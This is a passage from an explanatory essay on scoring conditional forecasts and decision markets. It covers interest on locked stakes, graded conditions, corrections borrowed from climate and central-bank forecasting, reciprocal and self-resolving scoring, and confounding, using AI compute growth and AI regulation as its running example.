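The longer wait drove away most of the money but made the price only 0.72 points less accurate, and paying interest removed about 83% of that loss in accuracy. Maresca's theoretical model had predicted an error of about six points. An earlier study of the betting site Intrade found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days to run. Maresca suggests that real markets err partly because distant events are hard to predict, whereas the simulated traders had equally good information at both horizons.

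The 0.72 figure is probably too low for an unlikely conditional branch. It comes from ordinary markets, where every bet was certain to count. The table of thresholds shows that when a condition has only a 10% chance of being met, the smallest error worth correcting is more than five times as large. Maresca also left out the most cautious agents because they had rarely bet in pilot runs. Human traders may react differently from AI agents.

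Kalshi and Polymarket pay interest on a position's current market value. If the ticket in the example fell from 50 cents to 25, it would still have a 90% chance of being refunded at 50 cents, so its expected value would be 47.5 cents. A platform that paid interest on the quoted 25 cents would compensate the trader for only about half of the money at stake. Conditional markets should pay interest on the refundable amount instead. Even then, the trader's expected profit is one cent a ticket, which may not justify much research. A market with few informed traders is cheap to manipulate.

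Another remedy is to let traders use the same money for several bets when only one of them can count. A trader who has already put 50 cents on the "no statute" branch could also use it to back a bet on the "statute" branch. The only extra cost would be the second year's interest if a statute passed, or 0.10 × 2.1 ≈ 0.2 cents on average. The smallest error worth correcting on the "statute" branch would fall from 22 points to about two. This wouldn't work for conditions that could both hold, such as "if no statute passes" and "if scaling continues", because a trader could lose both bets and would need money for each.

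An organiser could get around that with a lottery. It might run 20 conditional markets and announce that it will pick one at random to count and refund the rest, so that traders could use the same money in all 20. But a bet would count only if its market was picked and its condition held. If the condition has a 10% chance, that happens one time in 200. A trader who put the same stake in all 20 markets would expect to earn only about as much as from a single market without the lottery. The organiser could make traders' research more worthwhile by offering a much larger subsidy in every market, since it would have to pay out in only one.

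## Scoring when the condition fails, half-holds or is never settled

An organiser can avoid annulling some forecasts by asking about more than two versions of the condition. Climate scientists and economists have found ways to judge forecasts whose assumptions turned out to be wrong. A few researchers have tried to score forecasts that will never have an outcome.

### Forecasting along a scale

The condition "if scaling continues" puts a cut-off on something that varies by degree. Under the version written earlier, scaling continues if the computing power of the chips sold in 2027 is at least twice that of the chips sold in 2026. The forecast would count if computing power grew by a factor of 2.05 but be cancelled if it grew by a factor of 1.95, although the two worlds would be almost identical.

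A graded condition avoids the cut-off. The organiser names a quantity, forecasters give a probability for each of several values, and the organiser scores the probability that matches the value that occurred. Here is an invented forecast of A (computing power doubles in 2028):

| Growth in computing power sold, 2026 to 2027 | Chance of A |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 30% |
| 2.0× | 50% |
| 2.5× | 65% |
| 3.0× | 75% |

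The organiser joins these points with straight lines. If growth is 2.2 times, the forecast is 56%, and its Brier score is 0.19 if A happens and 0.31 if it doesn't. A dispute over whether growth was 1.95 or 2.05 times would move the forecast only from 48% to 51.5%. The organiser still has to name one source in the question, since measures of scaling differ by much more than that.

Honesty remains the best policy. Let x be the growth rate, p(x) the forecaster's belief at that rate and r(x) the report:

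Expected penalty = sum over x of P(x) × {[r(x) − p(x)]² + p(x)[1 − p(x)]}

This is smallest when r(x) = p(x) at every value. The straight lines cause a slight distortion, because someone whose beliefs bend sharply between 2.0 and 2.5 can't report the bend and scores best by shifting the nearby points a little. Spacing the points more closely fixes that. A bigger weakness is that each result tests only one point on the curve, so it would take several years with different growth rates to learn whether anyone had the slope right.

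Statutes have no natural scale, but an organiser can add a branch for weak ones. The forecaster discussed earlier gave A a 70% chance without a statute, 70% with a weak statute and 43% with a strong one, for a weighted average of 50% for statutes in general. With only two branches, a ruling on a weak statute decides whether the organiser scores 70% or 50%. With three, the organiser scores 70% whether the resolver calls the law weak or says there is no binding statute. The dispute is then over whether a statute is weak or strong, and those forecasts are 27 points apart. The extra branch therefore helps only if that line is easier to draw, as it might be with a test based on penalties.

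If a panel remains split, the organiser can score both branches and weight them by the votes. Say three of five lawyers rule that there was no binding statute, and A happens. A forecaster who gave A a 70% chance without a statute and 50% with one gets 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.154. The same method would suit the economists' scenarios for 2030. On a panel of 100, three people changing their minds would shift the weights by three percentage points rather than switch the whole score to a different forecast. The panel would still have to vote before it knew the outcome.

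### Correcting climate projections

A climate model calculates how much the Earth will warm if emissions follow a given path, but its designers can't be expected to know which path governments and companies will choose. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues therefore used two methods to judge 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001.

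They first compared the predicted warming with the warming that happened. Then they corrected for "forcing", which is the net energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. For each model, and for the real world, they calculated:

Implied warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. A model passes if its figure matches the real one within the margin of uncertainty, even if its designers assumed the wrong emissions.

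Ten of the 17 projections matched observations before the correction and 14 did afterwards. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

| Projection | Skill before correction | Skill after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, middle emissions | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, low emissions | 0.66 | 0.28 |
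| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The climate scientist James Hansen presented his projections to Congress in 1988, and critics still cite them as a failure. His middle scenario projected 54% too much warming, but it assumed that forcing would rise 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of roughly 21%, which is within the margin of uncertainty.

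The unchanged average shows that the correction doesn't make every projection look more accurate. Mitchell's projection was accurate before the correction but not after it, probably because two mistakes had cancelled out. His model left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made the warming too high. The method doesn't work for Hansen's low scenario, which assumed that forcing would stop rising after 2000. Oceans keep warming for years after forcing stops rising, so the ratio of warming to forcing is misleading. For most of the other projections, forcing grew at a rate within a factor of 1.3 of the real rate. A chart in the latest assessment by the UN climate panel (IPCC), *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, repeats both comparisons.

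An AI forecast could be corrected in the same way. Suppose someone expected the computing power used in training to grow 25-fold in two years and a test score to rise by 28 points, at a rate of 20 points per tenfold increase. If computing power grew only tenfold and the score rose by 18 points, the published forecast was 56% too high. Correcting for the actual growth in computing power lowers the forecast to 20 points, which is 11% too high.

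This correction is harder to justify for AI because it assumes a stable link between computing power and test scores. Climate scientists have good physical reasons to think that warming is roughly proportional to forcing when forcing changes slowly. A judge of AI forecasts has no similar basis for deciding how much of a rise in test scores came from computing power and how much from better algorithms or training data, and the proportions may change from year to year. If algorithms improved unexpectedly, a forecaster with a poor theory of scaling could look right after correction. Good results also attract investment in more computing power, while a warmer year has little immediate effect on emissions. And many AI forecasters don't state how much computing power they assume, so the judge has no assumption to correct.

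### Forecasts on an assumed interest rate

Central banks often forecast growth and inflation on the assumption that interest rates will stay where they are, even when staff expect rates to move. If rates are at 5% and staff expect a cut to 4%, which they think would add half a point to growth, they might publish a growth forecast of 2.0% while privately expecting 2.5%. If rates do fall to 4% and growth is 2.7%, the published forecast is wrong by 0.7 points, but 0.5 of that comes from the assumption.

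Outsiders can see the published forecast but not the private one. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, worked around this by assuming that the two differ in proportion to the gap between assumed and expected interest rates:

Published forecast − private forecast = sum over quarters of (effect of rates × gap in rates)

They took expected rates from the futures market and used the banks' past errors to estimate the effects. They checked whether information a bank already had could have predicted the rest of its error. If so, the bank had used its information inefficiently.

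Faust and Wright applied the test to 85 forecasts by the US Federal Reserve's staff and 22 by the Bank of England, and found inefficiency in both sets. In many cases the evidence was stronger than in a test that ignored the interest-rate assumption. But these results depended on the banks and the futures market expecting the same rates. Without that requirement, there was only limited evidence of inefficiency in the Federal Reserve's forecasts and none in the Bank of England's. In the published version, Faust and Wright (2008) concluded that conditional forecasts are a "substantial impediment" to judging central banks, and that poor forecasting could go unnoticed for longer than if banks published what they expected.

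A simpler option with a computer model is to rerun it with the interest rates that occurred. Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, did this with a statistical model of seven US economic variables, including growth, inflation and interest rates. For each quarter from 1991 to 2007, they estimated the model on earlier data only, gave it the actual path of interest rates over the next two years, and compared its forecasts with the results. Any error then came from the model rather than from a wrong guess about rates. The growth forecasts were biased at most horizons, and the inflation forecasts used information inefficiently.

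Clark and McCracken also showed that ordinary accuracy can be a poor guide to conditional accuracy. In one simulation, they reversed the relationship between the shocks to two variables. Tests of the ordinary forecasts rarely detected the change, but a test that compared conditional with ordinary forecasts detected it up to 94.5% of the time. Someone with an excellent record on ordinary AI questions might therefore still be wrong about what a statute would do.

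Faust and Wright relied on a long series of forecasts that the same institution had made in much the same way, and Clark and McCracken needed a model they could run again. AI forecasting rarely has either. A person in 2029 can't reliably say what they would have forecast in 2026 if they had known the growth in computing power, because they also know what happened next. A graded forecast avoids this problem by having people write down their answers for each growth rate in advance. An AI forecaster could be easier to test, since its operator could keep an unchanged copy and later give it the growth rate but no other news.

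### Predicting other forecasters

Neither kind of correction helps with a branch that never occurred. If Congress passes no statute, nobody will find out whether computing power would have doubled with one. Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains.

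To test the idea, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. One group competed to win prizes for the best Brier-style scores. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. The table gives median errors, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower is better.

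| Group | Central forecast | Full range of percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecasts, the reciprocal group was about as accurate as the Brier group (p = 0.40). It did slightly worse on the full range (p = 0.03), and it beat the control group on both. People in the two scored groups also spent similar amounts of time on the survey. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people. But the superforecasters whom the reciprocal group was trying to match were competing for accuracy prizes on questions that would resolve within weeks. On a branch that never occurs, the other team has no such prize to give it a reason to forecast honestly.

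The second study was closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies or combinations of policies. The two teams' rankings of the policies' effects in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Nobody could score those estimates, but the forecasters also predicted deaths without any sudden change in policy. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The forecasters may still have been right about which policies would save the most lives, but strong agreement didn't guarantee accuracy.

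Reciprocal scoring can also reward a forecaster for hiding a disagreement. Someone who gives A a 50% chance with a statute, but expects the other team's median to be 60%, does best to report 60%. Of the 19 people who completed a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven admitted that they sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

Karger and colleagues address the risk that forecasters rewarded for matching answers will match without doing the work. In their example, three people estimate how many will die in pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and the prize would be the same. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one person who always works hard and making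 sure the others know it, so that lazy answers no longer match. Large teams also help with private information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it can expect the other team to know about it.

This deals with laziness better than with shared mistakes, because it assumes that everyone who works hard expects the others to reach the same answer. If AI forecasters rely on the same mistaken theory of how regulation affects chip sales, more work could just make them agree more closely on the wrong answer.

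### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a sequence of forecasters instead of two teams. Their market works as follows:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with whatever they know privately, and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
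3. The organiser treats the last trader's report as the answer, and pays earlier traders for moving the forecast towards it.
4. The last k traders receive a flat fee.

If q is a trader's report, q₀ the report before it and r the last report, the trader receives:

Payment = r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − q₀)]

At $100 per unit, a trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 60% gains about $6 if the last report is 70% and loses about $2 if it is 50%. Nobody has to observe the outcome, so the market could run on the "statute" branch even if no statute passes.

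The flat fee is needed because the last trader learns from the earlier reports. Someone who reported just before the end could exaggerate, pull the last report in the same direction, and profit. With enough traders in between, each adding new information, the exaggeration has little effect on the last report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, if k is large enough, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no trader can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

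They also prove a limit on how far a trader's expectation of the last report can differ from the trader's own belief. If each trader has a single yes-or-no clue that is right with probability a, the limit works out as:

Largest gap = ¼ × [a/(1 − a) − (1 − a)/a] × {2√[a(1 − a)]}ᵏ

To guarantee a gap of no more than one percentage point:

| How often each clue is right | Later traders needed |
|---|---|
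| 90% | 11 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 60% | 149 |

AI policy probably belongs near the bottom of this table. Even with clues that are right 70% of the time, an organiser who wanted about 100 traders on average would give the market a 1% chance of closing after each report. The market would then have a 36% chance of closing within the first 45 reports, and if it did, everyone would get the flat fee and no score.

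The proof has five assumptions. Traders are perfectly rational and indifferent to risk, and they all know this about each other. They start from the same beliefs. Different clues always lead to different conclusions. Every clue is at least slightly informative, and none is close to conclusive. The clues are independent of each other given the true answer. Proofs about ordinary prediction markets also rely on most of these assumptions, but independence matters more when there is no outcome to correct the price. If 100 traders have all read the same Epoch AI report, they share one clue, and the last trader knows hardly more than the first.

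Srinivasan and colleagues' method is less open than reciprocal scoring to the charge that it rewards mere agreement. Apart from flat fees, traders earn money only by moving the price in a direction that later traders confirm, so they earn nothing more if they all repeat the same number. They could still profit from a shared mistake if early traders introduced it and later ones believed it. Srinivasan and colleagues say experiments on related methods have had mixed results, and they call for tests of their own method.

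Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-Resolving Information Markets*, ran a small experiment with a simpler design. Six people bet on the share of black balls in a virtual urn after seeing a few random draws. In each of ten rounds, three traded in a market that paid according to the true share, and three in a market that paid according to its own closing price. The closing time was secret, so nobody could safely wait to make the last trade. The researchers expected people to answer the question as asked, because it was the only thing everyone could coordinate on.

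The average squared error was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. Nearly all the difference came from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% and the truth was 28%. Without that round, the errors were 0.013 and 0.014. The experiment shows that a self-resolving market can work, but it is far too small to show that one usually does. Traders also read in their instructions that the closing price represented the market's judgement of the probability, which may have encouraged them to be honest, and random draws from an urn are close to the independent clues that the theory requires.

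### Correcting for an unreliable answer

Surrogate scoring, which Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen proposed in 2020, starts from a stand-in for the truth that is sometimes wrong, such as an expert's verdict. If the organiser knows how often it is wrong, the score can be adjusted so that the mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose the stand-in is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the truth is, and a forecaster says 70%. The ordinary Brier score would be 0.09 for "yes" and 0.49 for "no". The adjusted scores are:

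If the stand-in says yes: (0.9 × 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.49) / 0.8 = 0.04
If the stand-in says no: (0.9 × 0.49 − 0.1 × 0.09) / 0.8 = 0.54

When the truth is "yes", the forecaster scores 0.04 nine times in ten and 0.54 the other time, for an average of 0.09. When it is "no", the average is 0.49. A perfect resolver would have given these same two scores, so the forecaster still gets the best expected score by reporting honestly.

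This could work well when an outcome happened but the records are poor, for example if chip makers' sales figures for 2028 were incomplete. An organiser could measure the error rate on years with good records, but there are no such years for a branch that never occurred. Liu and colleagues estimate error rates from how often forecasters agree across many similar questions, which requires the forecasters' mistakes to be independent. If two experts share the same wrong theory, their agreement makes both look reliable.

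The best way to test all these methods is to use them on questions that will eventually have answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call scores based on other people's forecasts a "silver standard", to be trusted only where they have been shown to work, for instance by predicting real outcomes. They suggest that every long-range question also ask forecasters to predict the other team's median.

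In the AI example, everyone would forecast both branches and get reciprocal scores for both straight away. If no statute passed, the "no statute" forecasts would also get Brier scores in 2029. If, over many such questions, the people with the best reciprocal scores also had the best Brier scores, that would be a reason to give some weight to their reciprocal scores on the "statute" branch. However, they might understand chip sales under current law much better than under a law nobody has seen.

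## Why a conditional probability is not the effect of the condition

In the AI example, the forecaster gives A (computing power doubles) a 70% chance without a statute and a 50% chance with one. A statute's effects may explain none of this gap. The forecaster may expect Congress to act only if the public turns against data centres, and that backlash could slow chip sales with or without a statute.

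Learning that something happened is different from making it happen. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives a medical example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, so a life insurer would want to know a customer's level. But people with high levels are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death slightly at most.

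Statisticians write the chance of A if someone makes B happen as P(A given do(B)), rather than P(A given B). To calculate it, they start with a model of what causes what. As *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) explains, they replace the equation that normally determines B with a fixed value and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### A president who makes no difference

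Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, showed that a conditional market can mislead voters even if every trader knows the truth. The example is an imaginary US election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, at a time when North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, is threatening a nuclear attack. The world is in one of seven equally likely states:

| State | Kim overthrown? | Who wins | Attack on the US, whoever is president |
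|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Clinton | Yes |
| 2 | No | Clinton | No |
| 3 | No | Bush | Yes |
| 4 | No | Bush | No |
| 5 | Yes | Clinton | No |
| 6 | Yes | Bush | No |
| 7 | Yes | Bush | No |

In this example, there are seven equally likely scenarios, and the president has no effect on whether an attack happens. Clinton wins in three scenarios, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. The market would therefore put the risk of an attack at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. But if someone could install either candidate by force, the risk would be 2/7 whichever one they chose. Voters who took the market prices as advice would choose Bush, even though electing him would not lower the risk.

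The prices differ because Kim's survival affects both the risk of an attack and the election. Clinton wins half the time if Kim survives and a third of the time if he doesn't. One reader asked when people would learn Kim's fate, and Anders_H replied that the problem arises when people trade before the news and vote after it. Anyone who traded after the news would see the same risk of an attack under either candidate, 1/2 if Kim had survived and zero if he had fallen.

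### When laws follow accidents

A law that reduces harm can look as if it increases it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident in early 2027. Congress passes a strict law by the end of the year 80% of the time after an accident and 10% of the time otherwise. The outcome is that AI failures do at least $1 billion of damage in 2028. An accident is a sign that AI systems are less reliable than people thought, so it makes later damage more likely, but the law reduces the risk in either case. In 1,000 such worlds:

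| | Worlds | Worlds with damage in 2028 | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, strict law | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| Accident, no law | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| No accident, strict law | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| No accident, no law | 720 | 72 | 10% |

Damage occurs in 52 of the 240 worlds where the law passes (22%) and in 88 of the 760 where it doesn't (12%). These are the correct conditional probabilities, and an opponent of regulation could quote them as evidence that the law is dangerous.

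To find the law's effect, an analyst weights each row by how common accidents are overall, instead of how common they are in worlds where the law passes:

P(damage given do(law)) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10
P(damage given do(no law)) = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16

So the law reduces the risk by six points, although the conditional forecasts suggest that it adds ten.

A common cause can also hide an effect completely. If Congress passed the law after only 27% of accidents, both conditional forecasts would be about 15%. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide from a developer of AI forecasters, says that if the two forecasts are nearly identical, the condition doesn't bear on the outcome. That rule is reasonable for prediction, but anyone who applied it here would overlook a law that prevents more than a third of the risk.

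An organiser could ask for all four forecasts and then weight them. Anders_H doubted this would be practical, because each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of questions. Ten causes would require 2,048 conditional forecasts, nearly all of which the organiser would later annul, and people may disagree about which causes belong on the list. Adjusting for the law's own consequences is also a mistake. If the law works by making companies test their models more, comparing only worlds with equal amounts of testing would hide the benefit.

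### Other sources of the gap

The common cause of the condition and the outcome may be someone's character. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), discusses a play-money market that gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks the difference is probably because NATO and Russian planes would clash. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and such leaders might send tanks as well.

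Sometimes the outcome causes the condition. Dynomight imagines a climate treaty that does nothing. If emissions rise, the weather gets frightening and voters demand the treaty, so emissions are more likely to have risen in worlds with the treaty. A question about whether AI will do $1 billion of damage by 2030 "if a strict law passes by 2030" has the same problem, since the damage could come first and prompt the law.

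The usual solution is to set the condition's deadline before the outcome. The running example mostly does this, because the deadline for a statute is the end of 2027 and A is about sales in 2028. However, A compares those sales with 2027's, and booming sales in 2027 could alarm Congress into legislating and would also be harder to double.

Getting the order right doesn't remove common causes, and the hardest one to adjust for is information that only the decision-maker has. Hanson was already warning about this in his slides on conditional markets, where he called it decision selection bias. His example is a company's board that is deciding whether to fire the chief executive. In this version, with invented numbers, the board is about to receive one of two equally likely reports, which traders won't see:

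| Report | Share price if the board fires the chief executive | Share price if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | $100 | $70 |
| Good | $110 | $120 |

After seeing the report, the board will choose whichever option gives the higher price. Averaged over both reports, firing is worth $105 and keeping $95, so firing is the better choice for someone who hasn't seen the report. But the board fires only after the bad report, so the market price is $100 "if fired" and $120 "if kept", which makes keeping look better. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* describes his own example as a worst case and argues that such reversals are rare. Even without a reversal, the gap between the prices can be much too big or too small.

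AI companies often know things about their models that outsiders don't. If a company pauses its next large training run, outsiders may reasonably suspect that it has seen alarming test results. They should then think an incident at that company more likely, even if the pause itself reduces the risk.

### Hanson's remedies

Hanson argues in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone uses that information to decide. Each of his remedies is meant to prevent this sequence.

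One remedy is to let insiders trade. If board members or their advisers can bet, the price will reflect what they know. Insider-trading law is an obstacle, which Hanson (2007) discusses in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*. GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014) mentions the risk that a court might object to an internal market because it spreads important information to all participants. A laboratory could still collect private forecasts from its staff. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that an outside body run AI forecasters with read-only access to every frontier laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. This remedy would help less when the condition is a federal statute. Members of Congress know their own intentions, but if an accident next spring will decide the vote,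 no insider knows about it yet.

One remedy is to announce when the decision will be made, so that people can forecast just before it, when there is little time for new information to appear. Someone who forecasts the 2028 damage just before the vote already knows whether there has been an accident. If there has, the forecasts are 30% with the law and 40% without it, which correctly shows that the law helps. This is probably the best remedy for legislation, because Congress usually announces its final votes. A laboratory could announce the day it will decide about a training run. If the date is uncertain, Hanson suggests holding a market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. But these forecasts come too late for anyone who wanted advice a year ahead.

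Hanson suggests deciding some cases at random. For example, a decision-maker could roll two dice and, on a double one, flip a coin to choose the policy. Forecasts that count only in those cases measure the policy's effect, because nothing but the coin influenced the choice. But adopting policies at random has large downsides, so he suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that would otherwise have passed. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens when a proposal is not adopted.

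A commenter asked whether the market would need a separate condition for the random rejections. The AI example shows that it would. Of the 240 laws, the lottery would block 12, eight of them after accidents:

| Branch | Chance of damage |
|---|---|
| Law passes | 22% |
| No law, for any reason | 12% |
| No law, because of the lottery | 30% |

The 12 blocked laws barely change the average for all worlds without a law. Comparing worlds with the law to the lottery cases alone shows that the law reduces the risk by eight points in the situations where Congress would want to pass it. However, the lottery branch has only a 1.2% chance of counting, so traders have almost no reason to correct a wrong price.

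*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a LessWrong post, proposes making decisions at random just 0.1% of the time, but one commenter pointed out that this works only for people who agree to it. Congress won't choose statutes at random, and someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple can't make Apple decide at random whether to sue. A laboratory could agree, and might randomise small choices that it makes often, such as which of its minor models get an extra month of testing, but doing the same with its largest training run would be reckless.

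**A close vote** is a bit like a coin toss. Hanson's *Conditional Close Election Markets* (2011) proposes forecasts that count only if a particular party wins and the margin is less than 1%. Six of the 57 US presidential elections he counted were that close, so each party's forecast would have about a 5% chance of counting. An organiser could do the same with bills that pass or fail by a vote or two, but party leaders tend to avoid votes they expect to lose, so narrow defeats may be rare and atypical. Dynomight adds that the closeness of a vote can itself affect what happens next. For example, a statute that passed by one vote might face an early attempt at repeal.

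Anders_H favoured a binding promise to let the market price determine the decision. In 2025, Dynomight and Hanson still disagreed about whether this works when they debated a market on coin flips.

### What the conditional number is still good for

An insurer planning for a world with a strict law should use the 22% figure, not the 10%, because two thirds of those worlds will have had an accident first and the insurer will have to pay the claims that arise in whichever world occurs. A chip maker deciding how much to build if Congress passes no statute should likewise use the forecaster's 70%.

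People can also use conditional forecasts to update on news. Before anyone knows about accidents or laws, the chance of damage is 14%. Someone who then learns only that a strict law has passed should raise that to 22%, while someone who already knew about an accident should already be using the 30% figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's measure of the value of information depends on this kind of updating, so an event can be a useful warning sign without causing the damage.

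People can also use the numbers to find out why they disagree. Suppose one person says 22% with the law and 12% without it, and another says 10% and 16%. They may agree about whether regulation works and differ only because the second person thinks Congress's decision has nothing to do with accidents. Dynomight would like to see more conditional markets, as long as readers treat them like observational statistics.

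### Perfect scores without causal knowledge

Suppose a hidden switch controls both a light and a bell. A forecaster who says the bell has a 100% chance of ringing if the light is on, and 0% if it's off, will always get a perfect Brier score, even if they wrongly believe that the light makes the bell ring. If someone turned the light on by hand, the bell would ring only if the switch was also on. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof that the conditional and causal probabilities differ in a model of this form.

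Two people could both give A a 70% chance without a statute and 50% with one. The first thinks a statute would frighten off investors, and the second thinks a backlash against data centres would cause both the statute and the slowdown. They will get the same score whatever happens, but they would give Congress different advice.

A forecaster who answers the causal question can score worse than one who answers the conditional question. In the accident example, someone who understood the law perfectly and reported its effects, 10% and 16%, would have an expected Brier score about 0.014 worse on the "law" branch and 0.002 worse on the other than someone who gave the best possible forecasts, 22% and 12%. A good record on conditional questions is therefore evidence that someone can predict what tends to happen together. To test causal knowledge, an organiser would have to score forecasts on decisions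 that were random or nearly random.

### Wording that narrows the gap

Adding "all else being equal" to a question doesn't help, because the resolver will never see a world in which only the law changed. It's better to change when people forecast and what they know. For a bill in Congress, an organiser could write:

> This question closes the evening before the last vote the bill needs in Congress. Will AI failures cause at least $1 billion in damage in the 12 months after the vote (a) if the bill passes that vote, or (b) if it fails?

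For a forecast that people need earlier, the organiser can split each branch by the most important common cause:

> Will AI failures do at least $1 billion of damage in 2028 if a strict law is enacted by 31 December 2027 and, before its enactment, (a) an AI accident has killed at least ten people, or (b) no AI accident has killed that many?

The "no law" branch needs the same split, with 31 December as the cut-off for accidents. Accidents on that branch could then happen later in the year than those on the "law" branch, so a fixed date for both, such as 30 June, would make the branches easier to compare.

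A laboratory's plans allow a more direct question. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* lists four assumptions under which it considers a forecast causal: one person decides, the forecaster has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. A question that tries to meet them might read:

> On 1 March the chief executive will either start the training run or delay it for six months, and has committed not to reverse the decision. Forecasters have seen the same test results as the chief executive. Will the company report a serious safety incident by the end of the year (a) if the run starts on 1 March, or (b) if it is delayed?

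FutureSearch gives the example of a policymaker deciding whether to back a legislative pause on frontier AI training. Conditional questions meant to guide one person's choice about legislation should likewise distinguish backing a bill from passing it. A senator can decide to support a bill, but its passage also depends on how everyone else votes, and their reasons may also affect the outcome being forecast.

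## When the forecast helps decide the condition

Suppose the chair of a Senate committee wants computing power to keep growing, has the deciding vote on a statute, and asks one forecaster for advice. The forecaster believes computing power has a 70% chance of doubling without a statute and a 5% chance under the harsh bill before the committee. The chair will pick whichever option has the higher forecast, and the forecaster's fee depends on their Brier score for that option.

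If the forecaster is honest, the chair blocks the bill and the expected penalty is 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.21. If the forecaster says that computing power has no chance of doubling without a statute, the chair passes the bill and the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. The organiser annuls the false forecast, so nobody tests it. The forecaster thus lowers the expected penalty by persuading the chair to choose the worse option, which is easier to predict.

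Annulment keeps forecasters honest only if their reports don't affect whether the condition occurs, and here they do. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to analyse the problem formally, in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes their result. If the decision-maker always follows a fixed rule, such as "pick the best-looking option", no scoring formula can make honesty about every option the forecaster's only best policy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites another result from Othman and Sandholm's work, about symmetric rules such as Brier's, which reward a confident "no" as much as a confident "yes". Under these rules, the decision-maker can't even count on getting both the best option and an honest forecast for it.

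### Correcting a price that won't count

A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each possible action, whose prices inform or determine which action someone takes. In futarchy, Hanson's proposal to govern this way, voters set the goals and markets choose the policies. Traders in a decision market earn money by improving a price, so they want the decision-maker to choose the action whose price they have improved most.

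Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Market prices imply a 67% chance that solar would make a profit and a 40% chance that wind would. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is 33%. If the trader corrects the solar price and leaves wind alone, the company invests in wind, the organiser annuls the solar market, and the trader earns nothing for providing valuable information.

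The trader can get paid by lying about wind. In the original example, the trader says wind has no chance of making a profit, though a forecast of 32% would be enough to make solar look better. The company then invests in solar, and the trader's correction to the solar forecast improves the Brier score by an average of 0.11 (the gap between 67% and 33%, squared). The company has a 33% chance of a profit when it could have had a 40% chance with wind.

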